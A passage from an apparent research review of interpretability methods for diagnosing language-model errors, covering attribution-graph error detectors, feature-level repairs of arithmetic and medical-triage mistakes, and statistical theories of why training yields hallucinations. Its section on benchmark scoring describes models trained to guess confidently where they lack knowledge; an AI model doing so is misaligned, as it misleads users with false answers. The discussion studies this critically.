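In the library example, suppose the programmer had never looked at the month table, but had recorded how many lines of code the program ran for each loan and how often one function called another. If he found that wrong charges tend to come from runs with few calls, he could flag suspicious charges quite well. He still would not know that the table lists February as having 28 days, even though his evidence came from inside the program.

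CRV's classifier uses statistics that measure how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they connect, but not what any feature represents. If an addition feature replaced a multiplication feature with the same activity and links, the statistics and the score would stay the same, even though this difference could decide whether the step was right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier does not check whether a feature for addition responds appropriately to the numbers in the problem.

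The statistics the classifier relied on most show how it separates thousands of steps, but they don't identify what made a particular step go wrong. Of the five levels of explanation, the classifier covers occurrence and, because it scores each step separately, a coarse form of location. A probe applied to each step would cover the same two levels.

Researchers can learn more from the graph itself, because it remains available after the classifier flags a step. In two flagged arithmetic errors, Zhao and colleagues found a feature associated with multiplication and corrected the output by changing its activity. These repairs are evidence that the output depended on that feature, and they would be equally strong evidence if a probe or a person checking the arithmetic had found the wrong step. Zhao and colleagues take them as evidence that the structural signatures are causally involved, but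 they changed one feature, chosen for its meaning, and not the density or any other overall property of the graph.

CRV's high detection scores show that graph statistics contain a good deal of information about errors. The method also begins to explain errors, but the claim that tracing can do this rests on what a researcher finds in an individual graph and then tests.

### Shallow graphs when a model misuses its sources

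Graph statistics can come closer to explaining an error when they distinguish parts of the input. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that fetch passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt. Such systems often answer wrongly even when the passages contain the answer. Llama 3 8B answered questions from three datasets, where each question required combining several passages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked the answers. The researchers took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each dataset and built a graph for each answer, merging all the features at a token into one node.

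The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and denser links than those of wrong answers, and their influence was spread over more tokens and less concentrated in a single hub. Correct answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18. The pattern held in all three datasets and in a second model, Qwen3 8B. This does not conflict with CRV's poor transfer, because the three datasets pose the same kind of task in the same format.

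Guo and colleagues interpret depth as multi-step reasoning, but a longer written answer also has more tokens and so allows longer paths. Some of the measures are also nearly equivalent. Average degree is 2E/V for a graph with V nodes and E links, and density is E/(V(V − 1)), so for graphs with the same number of nodes one determines the other, and agreement between them adds little support.

A neural network trained on these graphs detected wrong answers more accurately than asking the model whether its answer was right, by 11.5% on average. That is a weak baseline, since a similar yes-or-no question did far worse than a linear probe at detecting unsupported responses in experiments by Rathmayr and colleagues. Guo and colleagues did not compare their detector with a probe, so their result does not show that tracing detects these failures better than reading hidden states.

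A much smaller study, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), applies similar measures to Gemma 3 4B's answers to questions about images. It reports average differences between 50 correct and 100 false answers, too few to show how well such measures would distinguish individual correct answers from false ones.

In the second half of their work, Guo and colleagues come closer to explaining why the model answers wrongly. They gave it 667 questions, each with both helpful and misleading passages, and measured the influence between the question, the passages and the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the words of the question influenced one another less in the early layers, and the question was linked more strongly to answer words that also appeared in the passages. The researchers infer that the model began relying on superficially matching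 text before it had properly processed the question.

They then tested the idea by changing the model's attention. In the early layers they multiplied attention among question words by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5, and in the later layers they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% (about 34 questions), so the answers evidently depend on how attention is divided between question and passages. But they looked for the pattern and tested the repair on the same 667 questions, and the repair changed attention broadly in every answer. It may have helped by making the model generally less responsive to misleading text, regardless of what had gone wrong in a particular case.

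### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

CRV searches for statistical signs of failure and doesn't require a description of how the model should solve the problem. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead first identified a mechanism behind a model's correct answers, then predicted an error whenever that mechanism did not operate on a new question.

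One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A sensible algorithm computes two intermediate facts: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one. Their method, called counterfactual simulation, has three stages:

1. Find the part of the hidden state that holds such a fact. The researchers search for directions, the rows of a matrix Q, such that copying this part from one run to another changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. If the first run has the hidden state r₁ and the second r₂, the patched state is (I − QᵀQ)r₁ + QᵀQr₂. It keeps everything from the first run except the part under test.
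2. For a new question, copy that part of its hidden state into several runs that the model answered correctly.
3. Check whether those runs now give the answer that the copied fact should produce. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model answered the new question correctly.

The second and third stages are interventions, so this is a white-box method in a stricter sense than CRV. It also needs no examples of errors. Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with five tasks, then changed superficial details of the questions in ten ways that made the model less accurate. The table gives AUROCs for one change to each task. The probe uses the last token of the prompt.

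| Task and change | Best probability score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between bounds, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about people and places, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU), distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
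| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes, but it had no such lead on familiar questions. There, the ordinary probe did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and on following instructions (0.940 against 0.919), and output confidence did better on the exam (0.810 against 0.785). Changing the currency in the price task reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.627. The probe had apparently learned something that accompanied errors in the original questions but was not part of how the model compared prices.

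Part of the improvement comes from the choice of hidden state. Training the same kind of probe on the hidden state at the location of the causal variable raised its AUROC on names in another language from 0.607 to 0.806. A probe can therefore benefit from causal knowledge even without intervening when it checks an answer.

However, some parts of the early layers that strongly affected the answer predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model does the computations in these parts easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Similarly, every charge in the library program depends on the due date, but the program reads the date correctly even when the charge is wrong.

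The method works best when researchers already know the algorithm. On the exam, whose questions range from international law to abstract algebra, they knew only the mechanism for selecting an option, and the advantage on familiar questions disappeared. Chains of thought would pose the same problem, since each step may need a different mechanism. A failed check shows that the known mechanism did not operate reliably, but not what the model did instead.

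### A competition on robust mathematical reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that tests whether methods of this kind work on harder problems. Entrants are given a model that has correctly solved an olympiad-level problem, and must predict whether it would still succeed on variants of the problem, for example with different numbers. The aim is to distinguish a reliable method of solution from a brittle shortcut. Mathematicians write each problem as a template with a short program for the solution, so the organisers can generate variants with known answers. The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models.

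The organisers tried two simple baselines on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, neither of which traces the model's computation. A probe on hidden states was right in 58.4% of cases, and a classifier based on confidence during the chain of thought was right in 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures vary between test samples by 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points respectively, so it is uncertain which baseline is more accurate. A separate track for models below 10 billion parameters is meant to make transcoders practical to use.

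A winning entry would not necessarily show that internal evidence is needed. Štefánik and colleagues allow entrants to use the model's behaviour as well as its internal states, with up to an hour of computation per problem, so an entrant might do well by rewording the problem and running the model again. The planned test set has about 240 cases, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of at least 3 percentage points, so small differences between entries will mean little. The website of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* lists a deadline of 25 October 2026 for entries, checks of the results in November and a workshop on 11 December.

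## Arithmetic and medical errors that researchers tried to correct from inside the model

CRV's detection scores show that certain graph statistics accompany wrong steps, but not that anything in the graph causes the errors. To argue for a cause, Zhao and colleagues changed the activity of one transcoder feature in each of two failed calculations, and the model then reached the right answer both times. In a medical study that tried similar repairs on well over a hundred errors and counted every result, most of the errors remained.

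### Two corrected calculations

The first expression was (7*((5+9)+7)), which equals 147. Llama 3.1 8B correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, added the remaining 7 and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. In that step's graph, Zhao and colleagues found a very active feature in the last layer, number 91814, that was strongly associated with multiplication. They reran the solution up to the point of failure and held this feature at zero. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied 21 by 7 and answered 147.

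In the second expression, (-(5+(4*9))), the model correctly reached 41, but instead of changing its sign, it wrote "Subtract 41 from -1" and answered −42. The researchers suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41.

### From a correction to a cause

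Zhao and colleagues conclude that CRV's structural signatures are causally implicated in errors. To get there from the first correction, one has to accept five premises:

1. Feature 91814 represents multiplication.
2. It was active when the model chose the operation, and not only afterwards.
3. Holding it at zero is what changed the step.
4. The change removed a premature decision to multiply, and did not merely block the word "Multiply".
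5. Other errors that CRV flags arise in a similar way.

CRV builds its graph at the end of a step, when the text already contains "7 * 14 = 98", so a multiplication feature could be active in the graph whether or not it influenced the choice to multiply. Holding an inactive feature at zero does nothing, so if the clamp changed the output, the feature must also have been active earlier.

The feature's label is harder to check because the paper does not specify whether the researchers held the feature at zero throughout the corrected solution, which still ended with the model multiplying 7 by 21. If they did, the model can multiply without the feature. If they stopped holding it at zero before that step, they chose when the model could multiply, which required knowing the right order of operations.

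The most serious objection is that the change only blocked a word. After the last layer's MLP block, the network only has to convert the hidden state into logits. A feature there cannot affect any further computation at that token, and later tokens have no access to it, because attention in the last layer takes place before the MLP block. Apart from a final rescaling that does not alter the order of the tokens, the feature's whole effect is to add

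a · (d · u(v))

to the logit of each token v, where a is the feature's activity, d is its output vector and u(v) is the vector that the network uses to score v.

Suppose "Multiply" had a logit of 5.0 and "Add" a logit of 4.2, and the feature contributed 1.5 to "Multiply" and nothing to "Add". Without the feature, the logit of "Multiply" falls to 3.5 and the model writes "Add". Subtracting 1.5 from the logit of "Multiply" directly would produce the same text without a transcoder or a graph. Once the model has written "Add 7 to the result", the remaining steps are easy.

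In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters solve mathematics problems. A stronger model chose the next token only where the two models disagreed most. Replacing about 8% of the tokens recovered most of the stronger model's ability, without any direct edit to the weak model's activations. So if an intervention inside a model changes a word and the model then reaches the right answer, that is poor evidence that the intervention corrected the cause of the error.

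If an unmodified rerun would have repeated the error, the first correction still shows that the wrong step depended on this feature, which is the third level of explanation. But the feature is at the very end of the computation. In the library example, this is like finding that the wrong charge depends on the line that prints the bill.

The second correction has a different weakness. The wrong step contained two oddities, the −1 and the subtraction, and the correction removed only the subtraction. If the −1 came from reading the minus sign as "multiply by −1", then the fault was the choice of subtraction, as Zhao and colleagues suppose. If the −1 was the misreading, multiplying by it happened to cancel the error, much as doubling the daily rate did in the library program. Subtracting 41 from 0 would also have been correct, so the model did not need to multiply.

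The researchers report that CRV's feature importance pointed to a weak multiplication signal here. But the classifier's statistics do not show what any feature represents, so the researchers must have made this diagnosis by reading the graph themselves.

### Two successes without a success rate

The arithmetic dataset contains about 1,900 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues describe two repairs and do not report how many others they tried. Even if they had picked these two errors at random before trying any repairs, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%, since the chance of succeeding twice at that rate is about 2.5% (0.16 × 0.16). If they chose the errors because the repairs worked, the two successes barely constrain the rate.

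The researchers also had many possible changes to choose from. They suppressed a feature in one case and amplified one in the other, and a graph can contain up to 4,096 features. If one arbitrary change in a hundred fixed a given step, someone who tried a hundred changes would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked. The paper reports no comparison with other features, so it is unclear whether changing the multiplication features worked better than changing others would have.

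A successful edit at one location in a model is weak evidence that the behaviour originates there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tried to make a model more truthful by editing attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. It took 24 heads at random and searched for the best possible change to each. For five of them, the change worked as well as changes to a larger, carefully chosen set, even though a probe on any of the five would have been inaccurate. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) likewise found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were unrelated to the layers where editing the fact worked best.

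*CodeCircuit* (2026) presents a similar correction as support for Zhao and colleagues. A model asked to write a binary search wrote "high = mid" where it needed "high = mid - 1", and changing one feature in the middle layers corrected the line. This feature at least had later layers to act through. But it is another single example, so it adds little evidence of how often such repairs succeed.

Zhao and colleagues call their interventions exploratory and a proof of concept, "not a general-purpose solution". They acknowledge that the transcoder's features are only one possible way of dividing up the computation. But in their list of contributions, they describe the causal role of the error signatures as established.

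### Why the feature was active too early

Even if every premise about feature 91814 were true, the explanation would be that the model multiplied too early because a multiplication feature was active too early. That leaves unexplained why the feature was active too early. The model gets about 95% of expressions with three operators right, so something about this expression, or about how the solution began, must have made multiplication more likely than usual.

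The model may have attended to the "7*" at the start of the expression and overlooked the second pair of parentheses, or it may have treated 14 as the value of everything inside the parentheses. A researcher could investigate by building a graph at the token before "Multiply" and following the links into feature 91814. Zhao and colleagues do not report these links. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they might not show why the model attended to the wrong place.

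The two possibilities can also be tested on new expressions. If the leading "7*" causes the error, moving it to the end, as in (((5+9)+7)*7), should prevent it. The model should still tend to multiply too early if it mistakes 14 for the final value of the parentheses. This experiment needs no access to the network's internals, and its result would indicate which internal path to trace.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

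In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short descriptions of patients and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had labelled 144 of the descriptions as containing hazards, such as drug interactions, overdoses in children and obstetric emergencies. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's response contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

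Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), and the other model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, detected 51 (35%). Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, which routes its computation through labelled concepts that a user can adjust. It has 33,732 of these concepts.

Linear probes on Qwen's hidden states did far better. The best probe, at layer 23, distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model's hidden states encode and what its outputs reflect.

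The two figures are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other exaggerates the gap. Qwen's responses also correctly identified 84.4% of the harmless cases. For a yes-or-no output, the AUROC is the average of this rate and the 45.1% sensitivity, or (0.451 + 0.844)/2 = 0.65. On the same scale, the gap is about 0.33.

Part of the probe's score may also come from writing style. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A classifier that could only tell the physician's cases from real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, before the network had done most of its processing, so much of its score probably came from words and style. Testing a probe on the physician's cases alone would separate style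 from medical content.

The program's phrase list also did not recognise advice in the third person, such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which Qwen often gave. A refined list reduced the number of hazards counted as missed from 79 to 39, so at least 40 of the original misses may have been adequate responses. Basu and colleagues argue that this limitation affects responses with and without steering equally, so it does not bias the comparison. But a change that only made Qwen address the patient directly could still count as correcting an error.

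### Four methods of correction

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- Concept steering set the 20 Steerling concepts most associated with a type of hazard to chosen values between 0 and 1.
- Sparse autoencoder steering raised 20 features at Qwen's layer 14 to their average level in cases that Qwen had detected, or to twice that level.
- Activation patching, as they use the term, added a correction direction to the last token's hidden state at layer 22.
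- Truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering did the same at layer 23.

The last two methods use the same formula:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₂)/‖μ₁ − μ₂‖,

where μ₁ is the average hidden state for detected hazards, μ₂ is the average for missed ones, and α sets the strength. In effect, the study tests three methods, one of them at two neighbouring layers.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled | Net |
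|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
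| Qwen, TSV steering, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, TSV steering, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling counts cover only the physician's cases. Switching off the model's hazard concepts corrected 17 of its misses, although it should have caused more misses if those concepts drove detection. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 detections. Basu and colleagues attribute the corrections to general disturbance of the model's output, and a calculation supports this explanation. Steerling originally detected 36% of the hazards in these cases. Redrawing every response at random with that chance of detection would be expected to correct about 30 misses and spoil about 30 detections, close to the counts for random concepts.

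Steering Qwen at high strength gave the only net improvements. It probably had some real effect, since a random direction at α = 5 did more harm than good. But the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10. They also appear to have computed the correction direction from the same cases they then tried to correct, which would make the method look better than it would on new cases.

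The results also omit how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. A model that told every patient to call a doctor would get a perfect score in the table, because it would correct all 79 misses and keep all 65 correct detections. A score of +15 could therefore reflect either better judgment or a greater tendency to recommend care.

### Comparing the two studies

Basu and colleagues' results do not refute the corrections by Zhao and colleagues, because the two groups chose their interventions differently. Zhao and colleagues chose a feature for each error after looking at that error's graph. Basu and colleagues applied broad changes to many cases, selected for their correlation with hazards or with successful detection. They never traced how information about a hazard reached Qwen's answer. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, they mostly tested whether gray-box findings can be used to control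 the model.

The errors also differ. Llama's first mistake depended on a single word, and once the model had written "Add", the rest was routine. A triage response can be 300 tokens long and go wrong in many ways, so there may be no single word or feature that would fix it.

The medical study is more useful as a warning about isolated examples. At α = 1, a random direction "corrected" seven missed hazards. Two of those seven responses, printed next to the originals, would look much like the before-and-after pairs for Llama. Readers could tell that the direction had no useful effect only if they also saw that it left the other 72 misses uncorrected and spoiled seven correct detections.

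Basu and colleagues conclude that understanding what a model represents does not yet allow people to correct it reliably. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that interpretability research should be judged by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions. That is a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation is useful, but a poor way to judge whether it is true. The library's programmer could understand the leap-year fault perfectly but lack permission to edit the code. Conversely, blocking the word "Multiply" could repair a step whose cause nobody understands.

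### When a failed correction counts against a cause

A failed correction is evidence against a proposed cause only if the change reached its target, could affect the output, and should have fixed the error if that cause were the real one.

The autoencoder result fails this test. Basu and colleagues report that no output changed, even with random features and at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change at layer 14, but their procedure also replaced the hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction, which alone should have changed some outputs. An error in the code that applied the change would produce the same result. The autoencoder was also crude. It was trained on 62,662 tokens, compared with 10 billion for the Llama transcoders, and had about 1,455 features active per token instead of 128. More than a fifth of its features were associated with hazards,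 possibly because many of them distinguished invented cases from real messages.

Kirin carried out the missing checks before steering a model on logic puzzles. Adding a direction at zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly, the effect grew with the strength, and it lasted for about 32 tokens. Steering on the puzzles then changed the outputs, but not in the intended way. Because the checks had shown that the tool worked, this failure is evidence against the idea that moving along those directions corrects answers, though the evaluations were small.

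*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested two ways of changing a model's action by editing its hidden state. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the model choose that action in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole hidden state over the last 12 reasoning tokens with one from another run redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases. So the hidden state at that point influenced the action, but the chosen direction did not control it effectively. The paper notes that it had no direction already known to work on this model, which limits what can be concluded from the failed attempt.

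A signal that detects an error sometimes does not control the output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear direction perfectly separated invented entities from real ones from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it made fabrication worse. The direction that did change the model's behaviour was associated with refusing, and it was a weak detector.

Information may also be at the wrong token positions. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from the case description to tell emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the token where the model chose a lettered option, the signal was weaker and the medical features they had identified were inactive. Basu and colleagues' probe averaged hidden states over the whole input, but their steering changed Qwen's hidden state in layers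 22 and 23 only at the last token. The responses in their study were free text, so the same explanation may not apply. Still, a good probe score for the input doesn't show that the information was available where the model composed its answer.

Suppressing features that helped cause an answer may not change it, because other components can produce the same answer. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), researchers suppressed 88 features and amplified 195 others to try to make a model name Picasso instead of Vermeer. The probability of "Johannes", Vermeer's first name, still rose to about 50% within a few tokens. The suppressed features may well have contributed to the original answer, with other components taking over once they were suppressed.

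An intervention can also be too strong. When Yuan and colleagues blended hidden states in equal parts, the model could no longer solve any problems.

### What a convincing test would need

The roughly 1,900 wrong steps in the arithmetic dataset would be enough to test the multiplication explanation properly. A researcher could take the errors in which the model multiplied too early and split them in half. She would use one half to develop a rule for choosing the feature, the size of the change and the token at which to make it, using only a graph built before the wrong step. For each error in the other half, she would write down the step the model should produce after the change, then intervene once. She would then count how often the model produced the expected step.

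She would repeat the experiment with equally active features from the same layer that are unrelated to multiplication. She would also rerun each solution without changing any feature, because Zhao and colleagues analyze a model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, and that substitute might not repeat the original model's mistake. She would then lower the logit of "Multiply" directly. If this worked as well as suppressing the feature, the repair would not be evidence of a deeper mechanism.

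Asking the model for the answer alone would separate the two better. The model then doesn't write "Multiply", so blocking the word cannot help. If a feature in an earlier layer makes the model multiply too early, suppressing that feature should still change some answers from 105 to 147.

A control intervention must be the same size as the intervention it is compared with. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined claims that particular components give a model access to the causes of its own decisions. In the three main models, every apparent success failed a control designed for that kind of evidence. One result in a later extension survived, but the interventions compared differed in size, which weakened the case for a causal effect.

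An intervention's side effects should be measured on a separate test set. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) steered models to decline unsolvable mathematics problems, using 280 such problems to measure the benefit and 280 solvable ones to count wrongful refusals. It found a trade-off between the two. The equivalent test for Llama would be to suppress the multiplication feature at steps where multiplying is correct. If the model then adds instead, the intervention controls which operation it chooses without correcting how it orders operations.

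Even good results on all these tests would depend on assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers that made causal claims and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind those claims. They propose that authors list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For the two arithmetic corrections, the assumption most in need of testing is that the transcoder's multiplication feature corresponds to something Llama itself uses to choose an operation. One test would be to train a second transcoder separately. If its multiplication features do not predict and repair the same errors, the explanation may depend more on the transcoder than on the model.

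## Errors whose cause lies in training

If a researcher traced every step by which Llama 3.1 8B came to multiply 7 by 14 too early, and all her interventions confirmed the account, she would know what the network computed but not why training produced a network that computes it. The same question remains for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar names suppressed the refusal to answer. Answering it would require either a theory of what training tends to produce or records of how the developer trained each model.

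### Why true training text can still produce false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how training leads to errors. It begins with pretraining, in which a developer fits the model to a large body of text, and shows that a model would normally make errors even if that text contained none.

The argument connects generating statements with judging them. Kalai and colleagues define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The main bound is

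err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that the classifier accepts.

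For example, suppose every statement gives a birthday for one of 100 people, and the source mentions everyone equally often. There are 100 true statements and 100 × 364 = 36,400 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The training text includes 80 of the birthdays, and the model gives each of those statements its correct probability of 0.01. The model has also learned that the other 20 people have birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over 20 × 365 = 7,300 statements. Each gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400.

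The classifier therefore wrongly rejects 20 of the 100 true statements and makes no other mistake. True statements make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The accepted statements account for 80% of both the real text and the model's output, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 = 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 0.199.

The proof considers the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements that make up a fifth of real text, rejected statements must also make up a fifth of a calibrated model's output. Each true statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can account for very little of that fifth, and nearly all of it is false.

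A model can lower the bound by being miscalibrated. If it put all its probability on the 80 known birthdays, it would never state a false one, but δ would be 0.20 and the bound would fall to about zero. Pretraining should remove most of this miscalibration. Its loss is the average of −ln p(x) over real text, where p(x) is the model's probability for the text x. Kalai and colleagues show that scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down changes this loss at a rate equal to δ, so whenever δ is not zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss.

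"Why Language Models Hallucinate" rejects the idea that every language model must hallucinate. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would be a poor match for the text that models learn to imitate in pretraining.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

In practice nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from the training text, but the facts that appear exactly once provide an estimate. Suppose a text contains ten mentions of birthdays: six of Einstein's, two of Curie's and one each for two other people. Two of the ten mentions are of facts that appear once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. Alan Turing's estimator uses this rate as the probability that the next mention will be of someone whose birthday is not already in the text. A fact that appears only once could easily have been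 missed, so if there are many such facts, many others probably were missed.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, used this estimate to bound the error rate on facts that follow no pattern. The 2025 version adds questions and "I don't know" responses. For a singleton rate sr and N training examples, it states that with at least 99% probability

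err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. The formula gives a weaker guarantee unless the dataset is very large. With sr = 0.2 and δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

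The unavoidable errors concern facts that never appeared in the training data. The number of facts that appeared only once just indicates how many never appeared, and a model could in principle remember every fact that appeared once.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, so models rarely misspell words. Some errors occur because the model is unsuited to the task, even if the data are sufficient. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", however much text it trains on. Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar problem with counting letters. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. One difficulty is that the model receives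 the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

The order of operations in arithmetic is also a learnable pattern, so a missing fact does not explain why Llama multiplied too early. Under the theory, this error would probably count as a poor model of arithmetic, but that does not identify what training failed to teach Llama.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that these statements persist because developers also try to raise scores on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

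"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should decline.

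*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tests the effect of scoring on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions directly, then with a safeguard that generated two answers and declined if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, every model scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty for errors. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

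This shows that a scoring rule can make the less reliable version of a system look better, but not that such rules caused these models to guess. Testing that would require training models under different rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did something close to this by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. It found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how often a model guesses, but this result doesn't show whether they caused any particular commercial model to guess.

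### Objections to the statistical account

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This objection applies less to the 2025 version, which lets a researcher define the set of errors separately. That version still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which repeats many falsehoods, to produce even more errors.

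*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that wrong answers do not always come from guessing, since models also reproduce common misconceptions. A valid answer can also be marked wrong because the list of accepted answers omits it. The birthday model spreads its probability over 365 dates, so it would give different answers if asked repeatedly, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at Kalai's birthday. This kind of guessing does not explain the errors that Tan and colleagues found, which a model repeats in all fifteen samples.

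The bound is also weaker for the models people use. Later training often makes a model poorly calibrated, which increases δ and can reduce the minimum error rate it guarantees to zero. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The bound gives a reason to expect errors of a certain kind across a population of facts, but it can't identify the origin of a particular error. One would have to examine the training data to find out whether a false title reflects a missing fact, a false document or a failure of recall.

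### Checking answers against the training text

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did this for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They studied versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Their method compares what the text contained with what the model's hidden states, probabilities and answers show:

1. Take passages from the web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers in the training text, and identify the people, places and concepts they name.
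2. Search the whole pretraining text for exact matches to each name and count them.
3. Select a group of frequent names and an equally large group of names that occur exactly once.
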